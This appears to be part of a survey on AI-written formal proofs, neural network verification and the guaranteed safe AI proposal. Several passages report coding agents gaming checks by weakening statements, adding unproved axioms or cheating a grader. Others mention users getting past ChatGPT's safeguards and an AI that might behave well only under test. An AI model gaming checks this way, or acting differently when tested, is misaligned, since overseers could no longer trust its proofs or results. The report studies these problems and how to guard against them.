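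But a checker only decides whether a proof establishes the statement it receives. An agent that gets stuck can weaken the statement, or add an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that general coding agents did both on hard problems. A fairly simple remedy is for the people who run the agent to keep the statements where it cannot edit them, and to use a separate program to reject any proof that relies on unapproved axioms. With those precautions, Kleppmann is right that nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

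### The price of a single proof

Models have become very good at proving one statement at a time. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested this on Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Iris contains thousands of lemmas, smaller theorems that other proofs build on, and a harder one can take an expert hours or days to prove. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones without internet access. It proved every lemma, 79 percent of them on the first attempt, and the hardest took 4.7 hours.

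Iris is public, so the model may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial cases, the model's proofs differ from the originals. They also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and it proved all of those too, although proofs of the corresponding Iris modules already existed in Rocq. Models have also done well on other benchmarks. In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) found that GPT-5.4 could write code and proofs for 95 percent of 423 Lean specifications within 50 calls to the model.

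Figures for what this costs are harder to compare, because each group measured something different.

| Source | What the AI proved | Measured cost | What the figure omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Single functions, with code and specification supplied | About $0.25 to $2.90 in model fees per solved problem | Money spent on problems it failed to solve |
| Kan and colleagues | 4,257 Iris lemmas | 321 seconds of model time per lemma on average | Fees, because they paid a flat subscription |
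| Hickey | Mathematics and a small computer system | 28 million output tokens and 37 hours of his attention over 4.86 days | Fees, and the other 32 days of the project |

Even $2.90 pays for only a few minutes of an engineer's time, so proofs about isolated functions have become much cheaper. Hickey's records show that the need for a specialist's time has fallen less. He is a specialist, and although his agents often worked through the night, he still spent nearly eight hours a day with them during the measured period. He warns that nobody can derive a dollar cost per theorem from his records. He once calculated how much verification added to the cost of the work, but withdrew the figure the same day because another run changed it by a factor of 52.

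None of these researchers appears to be selling a verification product, but all three groups in the table measured their own systems or methods. Hickey's broader conclusion that verification is now essential to productivity goes beyond his evidence, because he didn't run a comparable project without it.

### Vero: from single proofs to whole repositories

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can verify a whole repository, the files that make up a software project. They translated parts of 43 real projects into Lean and supplied 2,705 specifications. One small example requires that a new bank account has a balance of zero. In the main test, an agent had 90 minutes to write a repository's functions and prove that they met every specification.

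The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, and the other two configurations completed two each. Every agent failed on the same ten repositories, even in an easier version of the test that supplied the code. GPT-5.5 proved 87 percent of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues count only complete repositories because the code might violate a specification that is left unproved.

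The remaining specifications were hard because they depended on facts that the agent had to discover. Suppose the hospital's dispatcher program has functions for accepting, reassigning and cancelling jobs. Proofs about all three might need the invariant that every accepted job is in exactly one robot's queue. An agent that works on each specification separately may never state this invariant, or may write a cancellation function that breaks it. In the completed repositories, helper theorems made up nearly three-quarters of the proof text, and almost every solution used at least one helper for several specifications. The other agents succeeded on 84 percent of specifications that needed no helpers, but on only 51 percent of those that needed a chain of four or more.

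GPT-5.5 was not close to finishing most of its 16 incomplete repositories, nine of which had more than ten specifications left. The grader rejected 14 percent of GPT-5.5's failed specifications for cheating. The time limit explains some of the weaker agents' results, since they were still writing proofs when time ran out.

For the Iris result, the model only had to fill in the proofs, because the experts who built Iris had already divided its theory into thousands of lemmas and put them in a workable order. The agents in Vero had to work out which lemmas they needed.

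Better organisation helps. Yao and colleagues built a system that records how lemmas depend on each other and allocates spending as the work proceeds. They tried it on the version of Vero with the code supplied, using models that Ye and colleagues had not tested. With Gemini-3.5-Flash it completed 26 repositories, while Google's standard coding agent completed three with the same model. With GPT-5.6-Terra the numbers were 23 and one. But 26 is only slightly better than the best result in the original study, where GPT-5.5 completed 25 without such a system, so the size of the gain may depend heavily on the models and settings.

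Agents sometimes made a proof easier by changing the program. In five cases, they replaced a project's algorithm with a simpler one that was correct but less efficient. The specifications did not include speed requirements, so the proofs still succeeded. AWS valued verification partly because it made faster code safe to use. A company with the same aim would have to put its performance requirements into the specification or measure performance separately.

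### Does AI-written code need proofs?

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that ordinary tests miss many errors. It uses 500 real issues from Python projects, each with a known correction and a set of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 425 of them. Other AI agents then wrote new tests to look for inputs on which its patch failed and the known correction did not, and found them for 134 of the 425 patches, nearly a third. Ma and colleagues call this "a quarter" because they divide by all 500 issues.

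The figure may overstate the number of real faults, because an issue sometimes allows behaviour that differs from the official fix. It still supports Kleppmann's view that AI-written code needs more checking than it usually gets.

AI-written tests exposed these 134 patches, so the result doesn't show that checking requires a proof. AI also reduces the work of writing tests, and Donaldson had already seen developers choose random testing when they didn't need a guarantee. In this experiment, however, the agents could compare each patch with a correct version, which most developers don't have. Without one, somebody has to say what the right answer is, and tests then need much the same information as a formal specification.

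### A histogram and a date form

One of the 500 issues concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. It sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. A correct function should return a box (xmin, xmax, ymin, ymax) that encloses all the original points. The specification begins by requiring, for every point (x, y),

xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax and ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax

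Suppose it stopped there. A function that always returned a box large enough for any chart would satisfy it, and a proof checker would accept the proof. Nothing would be cut off, but the histogram might shrink to a dot. The actual specification therefore adds that

some point has x = xmin, some point has x = xmax, some point has y = ymin, and some point has y = ymax

Now each side of the box has to touch a point, so only the tightest box will do.

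The proof also assumes that an existing function returns every point when told not to simplify. Ma and colleagues tested such assumptions by running the real functions. The proof covers a version of the correction written in Lean, not the Python code that draws the chart. Tests and AI reviewers have to establish that the two match, so even a complete specification doesn't give a full guarantee about the running program.

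An incomplete specification did mislead an agent in another case. A date form in Django, a framework for building websites, crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The form already had a fallback for ordinary invalid dates, which was to return the entered numbers as text. The agent specified two outcomes: either Python accepts the date, or Python rejects it and the form uses the fallback. The agent extended the fallback to enormous years, which stopped the crash, and proved that its version met the specification.

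The official fix has three outcomes. For an enormous year it returns "0-0-0", which the form then reports as invalid. The agent's patch returned "1234567821345678-1-1" and failed the hidden tests. Its specification ruled out the original crash, but it treated two kinds of rejection as one and omitted the text that the form should return, and a better proof could not have supplied that missing information.

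### When agents write the specification

Mistakes like this were common. Asking Opus 4.8 to write a specification and prove that its code satisfied it did not help the model resolve more issues. It resolved between 83.8 and 85.6 percent of them, depending on the verification language, compared with 85 percent when it only wrote a patch. With the Python verifier Nagini, it also read more than twice as many tokens per resolved issue.

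In a separate test, the agent had to write only a specification and a small program that satisfied it. In each of the four runs with Nagini, it proved that the program met the specification in at least 499 of 500 cases. But a panel of AI reviewers approved only 56 percent of its specifications, averaged over three verification languages. The rejected specifications usually described part of the required behaviour correctly and left the rest unspecified.

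When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct formal specification, the agent's success rate rose to 95 percent. Specifications in structured English raised it to 98 percent on the hidden tests, so much of the benefit came from telling the agent clearly what to do. Under stricter checks, 94 percent of patches passed with formal specifications and 80 percent with English ones, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the first check was a proof and the second was a search for counterexamples. Nobody ran the same search on the patches with proofs.

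Depending on the language, between 11 and 37 of the 500 supplied formal specifications also contained information that was missing from the issue. In one case, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn suggested limiting a threshold to 1, but the developers chose infinity, which an agent could not have deduced from the user's report.

Ma and colleagues tested only one model, and their reviewers were AI systems, whose judgements are evidence rather than proof. Eight of the twelve researchers work at AWS, which uses and develops verification tools, and Amazon partly funded Vero. Commercial bias is less of a concern because both studies report failures that are unlikely to promote verification.

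### How to check a specification

AI agents also wrote the correct specifications for the benchmark, but they could see the official fix and the hidden tests. They did much worse when they had to use a short report to infer what the developers wanted, which suggests that formal notation is not the main difficulty.

Knowing the answer also made the specifications easier to check. Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject the original faulty code. They also made small changes to the correct code, such as replacing one operator with another, and expected the verifier to reject most of the altered versions. Other agents wrote deliberately wrong programs and tried to get them accepted. A company could use the same methods on a new product, but it would have no official correction to compare with, and somebody would have to decide which programs count as wrong.

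A proof assistant can help find some mistakes in a specification without any information about the intended behaviour. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that two specifications contradicted each other. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method cannot detect a specification that is consistent but describes the wrong behaviour.

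Hickey concentrates his own effort on this problem. Before any work begins, he writes his aim in ordinary prose, AI agents look for gaps and contradictions in it, and he answers their questions. After the proof, the agents restate the result in simpler terms, and the proof checker confirms that the simpler statement follows from the one they proved. The restatement therefore can't be stronger than the proved result, but it may leave something out, so a person still has to read it and notice what is missing.

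Kleppmann suggests that AI could translate between formal and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. The Django case shows that such a loss can go unnoticed when the agent checks its own translation. The hospital's corridor rule would have the same problem, because an AI could perhaps prove either of its two formal versions without establishing which one the hospital needs.

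### Donaldson's four problems, with AI

Donaldson had blamed the limited use of formal methods on the scale of proofs, algorithms, tools and teams, and in 2026 he reconsidered each problem. He thinks AI helps most with long proofs, because a model can generate many candidates and a checker can reject the wrong ones. With AI, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. He dates the change to the models of late 2025. The Iris experiment supports his view, but Vero suggests that large proofs still need a structure that agents often fail to find.

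He is less hopeful that AI will overcome the limits of automatic algorithms. A language model cannot reduce the number of states a system can reach or make an undecidable problem decidable. It might still help with the kind of unstable proofs that delayed AWS's authorization engine. An agent could detect that a harmless change had broken a proof and adjust the proof until the solver accepted it again.

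Donaldson expects AI to make prototype tools much easier to build, such as an extension that lets a verifier read one company's unusual code. He is unsure whether it will produce tools that last. Ma and colleagues offer some support for the first point, since their agents prepared all 500 issues for three different verifiers. But when they tried 266 issues from another collection, no verifier could handle 22 of them, mostly because the requested change only renamed or moved code, and the specifications could describe only the values that a program computes.

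Donaldson also expects companies to need less expertise. He predicts fewer people with deep knowledge of formal methods and many more who know enough to use them. That could ease the shortage of people who write proofs, but it might leave fewer who can spot a subtle error in a specification. He also thinks teams could change verified software more often if AI repaired the proofs. This matters for programs like seL4, where a small new feature could require long repairs to the proof. Vero does not test such maintenance, which Ye and colleagues leave to future work.

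All these benefits depend on access to the best models, and Donaldson warns that using them at scale takes a lot of computing power.

### Use outside research

Adoption of formal verification has so far changed much less than the cost of producing a proof. Donaldson reports that it is increasingly routine for researchers in formal methods and programming languages to write their definitions and results in Lean or Rocq, which only specialist groups used to attempt. But in May 2026 Yao still described formal verification as rare in production systems. None of the experiments described here followed a company that used AI-written proofs in a product.

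Hickey came closest to a finished product with a small processor that he submitted to a shared manufacturing run. Of the 902 one-bit storage elements in the design he first submitted, 288 came from definitions checked in Lean and the other 614 from ordinary hardware code written by agents. The chip did not yet exist when he published, and the manufacturer expected to deliver it in May 2027.

Donaldson's next project, Keystone, has UK government funding and will use AI to build verified software for running large language models. He chose this target partly because its specification is unusually clean. The next token is a definite mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text, so an optimised program has to compute the same function. Intel's engineers had a similar advantage with division. The function describes only how the model computes its output, so a proof would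 not show that the output is true or safe to act on.

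## Verifying neural networks: from aircraft collision avoidance to current models

Donaldson's Keystone project aims to prove that a program correctly computes a language model's function. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove something about the function itself, namely that every input in a certain set produces an output within certain limits. If N is the network, P the condition on inputs and Q the condition on outputs, they want to show that

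for all x, P(x) → Q(N(x))

A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

### Two neurons

Suppose the hospital robot uses a tiny network to decide how hard to steer back towards the middle of a corridor. The input x is the robot's distance from the middle in metres, negative on the left and positive on the right. Two hidden nodes apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, and the output y is their sum:

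h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The designer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 while x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method carries intervals through the network. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 and 2, which is not good enough. The true maximum is 1, and the interval is too wide because the method doesn't account for both nodes depending on the same x. When h₁ is 1, h₂ has to be 0.

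Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. But each ReLU node can be on or off, so a network with n of them may need 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

A better bound can avoid some of the splitting. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and h₂ never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true values accumulate, so the best current tools start with lines like these and split only where the answer is still unclear.

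### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied exact verification to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They found that they could replace the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. It scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

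Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a node's output not to match its input, corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a node into cases only after correcting it several times. Often, splitting about a tenth of the nodes was enough for the bounds on node values to determine which case applied to each of the others.

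Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. For 42 networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead under the specified conditions. These proofs took about eight hours in total. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and attempts on four more timed out. One property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the error was in the property. Another counterexample confirmed a real discrepancy with the table, which they planned to fix by retraining.

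Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim its answers were fully guaranteed. The properties concern only the advice, so proving them does not show that an aircraft following it avoids a collision.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. They did this by turning a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU node can evaluate a clause:

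1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the formula has a solution. Extra nodes keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. The theorem is about the worst case, so tools could still be fast on the networks people actually build.

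### The state of the art in 2026

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in its main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

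The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94 percent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice throughout a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
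| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Chatbot question filters | 4,000 | Same label for rephrased sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | A controlled system stays safe | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Nine years earlier, Reluplex had taken many hours on some of these problems and failed to solve others. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, since the leading tools run on graphics processors.

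The 94 percent can't be generalised to all neural networks, because the participants voted on which problem sets to include, and the α,β-CROWN team had proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the problems unsettled on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This comparison is a little unfair to the transformers, because the organisers of that set had removed the easy cases. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than a ReLU network.

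Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report figures for image classifiers trained with the best current methods. When each pixel was allowed to change by about 3 percent of its range, one network labelled 57 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify only 35 percent. When the allowed change was a quarter as large, the figures rose to 84 and 66 percent.

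### Who checks the verifier?

Unlike proof checkers, most network verifiers are large, heavily optimised programs, and users must trust them when they report that no counterexample exists. The competition's organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and penalised even α,β-CROWN for one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other sets, and the transformer set contains few known counterexamples that would expose a mistake.

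To catch such errors, one problem set uses networks converted from 100 logic formulas with known answers, much as in Katz and colleagues' theorem. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

The second-place tool, Vibecheck, supports Donaldson's expectation that AI will make verification tools easier to build. Its developers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, and it settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner. One of the developers, Stanley Bak, had already built a well-known verifier, so this does not show that a beginner could do the same.

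### Language models

Frontier language models are much larger than anything in the competition. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an idea of what is possible near the current limit. It tests a method for certifying that GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, will predict the same next token, or piece of text, when the numbers that represent the input change by at most 0.002. Replacing a word would normally change those numbers far more. The method succeeded for 40 percent of 50 samples. These results are not strict proofs, because the method relied on a safety factor chosen by experiment after a smaller factor had produced some false certificates.

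Text also makes it harder to cover all the inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model might have to try every one. To avoid this, the verifier needs a compact description of the inputs that matter, such as a grammar. People can write a grammar for commands to a lift, but hardly for everything somebody might type into a chatbot.

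Even so, scale is the smaller problem. Verification tools can improve enormously within a decade, as they did on ACAS Xu despite a theorem that looked discouraging. But even if a future verifier could handle the largest models, somebody would still have to supply Q, the condition that the output has to meet.

For image classifiers, Q is usually "the label stays the same", and P allows only small changes to one picture. Researchers can state this property easily because it doesn't require defining a cat or a road sign. But a network that mislabels the original picture can still be proved to satisfy it, as long as it gives the changed pictures the same wrong label.

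Nobody appears to have written a condition on a network's inputs and outputs that captures "does not deceive" in general. If a nurse asks a hospital's language model whether a corridor is open and it answers yes, the answer may be honest, mistaken or deceptive, depending on whether the corridor is open, what information the model had and what the nurse will conclude. None of these is part of the output text. A designer could include the door sensor's reading in the input and require the answer to agree with it. That would be useful, but the model could still mislead the nurse with a true statement, such as "it was open at noon". A second network could judge whether answers are deceptive, but any proof that relied on it would be subject to its errors.

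The chatbot question filters in the competition come closest. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked, so one of the filters has to recognise such questions. Its developers generated rephrasings of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier checks whether the filter gives the right label everywhere in the box. A proof does not cover rephrasings outside the box, or the language model that produced the numbers. It also does not show that the chatbot answers a recognised question truthfully.

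Researchers who verify the plans of LLM agents have similar trouble with specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of English requirements into formal language usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. The only method it found in production use was monitoring during operation, which looks at most a few steps ahead.

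### Regulators and products

Aviation regulators are interested in network verification but have not made it a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied it with Collins Aerospace. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended, all of which matter for certification. The report did not recommend a particular method or tool.

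EASA has since begun to write rules. It opened a consultation on general guidance for trustworthy AI and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply that guidance to specific areas of aviation, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* on the Avionics and Testing Innovations trade site. The US regulator has preferred to learn from individual applications first.

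There is much less evidence of use in products. The ACAS Xu networks were an early prototype. Collins Aerospace contributed networks to VNN-COMP that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, but the company presented the networks as a realistic case for future aircraft. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* is a tutorial. The road-sign networks come from a university, so they are weak evidence of what carmakers do or what their regulators accept. None of these examples shows that a regulator has approved a product because of a proof about a network, although companies may not publish such work.

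### Verifying a small controller instead

Some researchers respond that nobody needs to verify the large model if it suggests what to do while a small, verifiable controller decides how the machine moves. They may also train a certificate, a function that separates safe states from those that could lead to danger.

Suppose the hospital robot is moving at speed v towards a closed corridor that is d metres away, and its brakes slow it at a rate a. It can stop in time if

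v²/(2a) ≤ d

At 1 metre per second, with a equal to 0.5, it needs 1 metre to stop. The condition is a certificate if it has two properties. First, any robot that meets it must be outside the corridor, which holds because d cannot then be negative. Second, a robot that meets it must keep meeting it, which holds if the controller brakes fully as soon as the two sides are equal. A robot that meets the condition at the start therefore never enters the corridor, whatever destination the language model has chosen.

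Researchers may not know a suitable formula for more complicated machines, so they train a network to find one. The verifier then checks the two properties for every state in a given range, so researchers don't have to trust the training. The VNN-COMP certificates cover control tasks with two to six variables. α,β-CROWN proved six of the certificates valid and refuted the other six.

These proofs cover what a system does over time, so they come much closer to what people mean by safety than a proof that an image's label is stable. They also suit current tools, which handle small networks with few inputs well. As with seL4 and Amazon's authorization engine, the verified part can be useful even if the rest of the system is unreliable.

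But the proof is only as reliable as its description of the machine. In a related set of VNN-COMP problems about keeping a small drone stable, the equations of motion are a network trained to approximate the physics. The certificate also depends on the robot having the correct value of d, so it offers no protection if the camera registers a closed door as open.

One way to include the camera in the proof is to train another network to generate images. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, this network takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene, and generates the image a camera would capture. A second network estimates the distance from that image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one unresolved. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the chosen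 input range, but a real camera may capture images the generator would never produce.

The approach also works only where designers can describe danger with a few measurable quantities. Distance and speed are enough to keep a robot out of a corridor, but they can't help check whether a language model has given a nurse misleading advice. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would extend the approach with a much broader world model and a gatekeeper that blocks unsafe actions.

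## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and its critics

The stopping-distance condition kept the hospital robot out of a closed corridor because it described how the robot moves as well as what its software does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. Its 17 authors include the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex. David Dalrymple was at ARIA, a UK research agency that has funded an attempt to put the idea into practice.

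Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails, assuming the world model is right. The world model is the main addition to neural network verification, because it covers what happens after the network produces an output.

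### A hospital's emergency power

Suppose a storm cuts the hospital off from the mains, and an AI runs its emergency supply, which consists of a generator and a battery. At the start of each hour the AI chooses how much energy, g, the generator will produce. If the battery holds b kilowatt-hours and the hospital uses d, an hour later it holds

b′ = b + g − d

This equation is part of the world model. The engineers cannot predict demand exactly, so the model allows it to be anything from 300 to 500 kilowatt-hours, and a proof has to cover every value in that range. The model also assumes that the generator can produce up to 500 kilowatt-hours and has at least a 99.99 percent chance of working all day.

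The specification requires a 99.9 percent chance that the battery ends every hour of the day with at least 100 kilowatt-hours, the reserve for the operating theatres.

The verifier accepts a choice of g only if the highest possible demand would leave the reserve intact:

b + g − 500 ≥ 100

If the battery holds 400, the verifier accepts a plan to produce 200 but rejects a plan to produce 150, because the battery could then fall to 50. When the AI proposes no acceptable plan, a simple controller runs the generator at 500, which always passes if the reserve was intact beforehand. The reserve therefore lasts all day unless the generator fails, so the guarantee is 99.99 percent, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI makes its choices.

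Dalrymple and colleagues define the parts as functions:

- World model: m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))
- Specification: ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]
- Verifier: V : Π × M → P([0, 1])

For each state in S and action in A, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over the AI's next observation and the next state. It gives a set because the engineers may be unable to settle on one distribution, as with the hospital's demand. The specification scores each policy (a rule for choosing actions) in each world model. Here the score is the lowest probability of keeping the reserve. The verifier returns a range that contains the score, in this case 0.9999 to 1. The system qualifies if that range lies within a permitted set, here 0.999 to 1. Ideally, society would choose that threshold through collective deliberation.

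### What the guarantee is worth outside the model

The figure of 99.99 percent holds only if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is certain to be safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the plan also has a probability δ of failing within the model, the two risks add up to at most

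δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each hour that demand exceeds 500, perhaps because staff have plugged in heaters. Over a day, δ is 0.01 percent and the risk that the model is wrong is 0.24 percent. The total of 0.25 percent is above the hospital's limit of 0.1 percent, even though the proof is flawless. Over a year, the chance that the model is wrong at least once is 58 percent.

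The proposal has two safeguards against this. Developers can approve a system for a short period and then verify it again. They can also monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a backup. If demand passed 500, for example, the backup might cut power to the laundry.

### Grading the three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

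| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests of stated properties |
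| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
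| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The emergency supply would have a level 9 verifier, a level 3 specification and a level 3 world model once power engineers had audited that model. A system can mix levels, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and its users loosely.

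Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify than a battery reserve, because the effects of advice depend on many facts about the world and people disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful. Dennis and colleagues could check rules of that form because a BDI program stores its beliefs explicitly, but extracting beliefs from a neural network is difficult. A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of patient complaints, may stop tracking harm once a capable AI is optimising for that number.

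They reply that most approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what an AI should do, and that better AI will help people write and criticise specifications. That is fair, but approaches that offer weaker assurances can work with a rougher specification.

The paper's eight examples vary greatly in difficulty. For self-driving cars, the paper describes models of road users and weather, monitors that check the models' assumptions, and simpler rules for the backup system. For medical diagnosis, the world model includes "a model of the human body", and for stabilising the climate, it is a model of how the climate responds to different interventions. Neither model yet exists in a form that would support a proof.

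### The claim that there is only one path

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already made the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AGI (AI that matches people across most tasks). Both men later co-wrote the 2024 paper, which calls its approach part of a portfolio and accepts that there may be other routes to a guarantee.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and writes them as programs that include proofs of compliance. Special hardware runs a program only if it has such a proof. Drones and DNA synthesisers also require proof before they act. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy would generally not be neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach can keep the network and check its proposed outputs. They suspect this may be easier, just as the rules of chess are simpler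 than a strategy for playing it well.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that no other path exists. Under this theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. They infer that if there is no proof that a computer is safe, there must be a way to violate its safety, which a powerful AI may find and a malicious one will exploit.

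The theorem, however, guarantees a violation only in some system that fits the axioms, which may not be the actual computer. Even if a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find. The argument better supports a more modest rule that Omohundro also defends, which is to design systems from the start so that people can verify them.

### Rules for living things

In August 2024, Omohundro replied online to a critic of both papers. The critic had argued that nobody can derive strong guarantees about the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that the fundamental laws are complete enough, because they predict every experiment at energies below 10¹¹ electronvolts, away from extreme gravity. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, well within that range.

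But knowing the laws does not make the calculation feasible. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has trillions of far more complicated cells, and a new virus might take years to do its harm.

Omohundro's best response is that a proof can bound what a system does without simulating it. A weight m on a spring of stiffness k follows the equation

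m x″ = −k x

where x is its distance from rest. From this it follows that the energy

E = ½ m v² + ½ k x²

never changes, where v is the weight's speed. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from rest, however long it swings. The emergency supply has a similar shortcut, because the verifier doesn't need to simulate the hospital's equipment. For this to work on a virus, somebody would have to find a simple quantity that limits the harm it can do, and nobody has proposed one.

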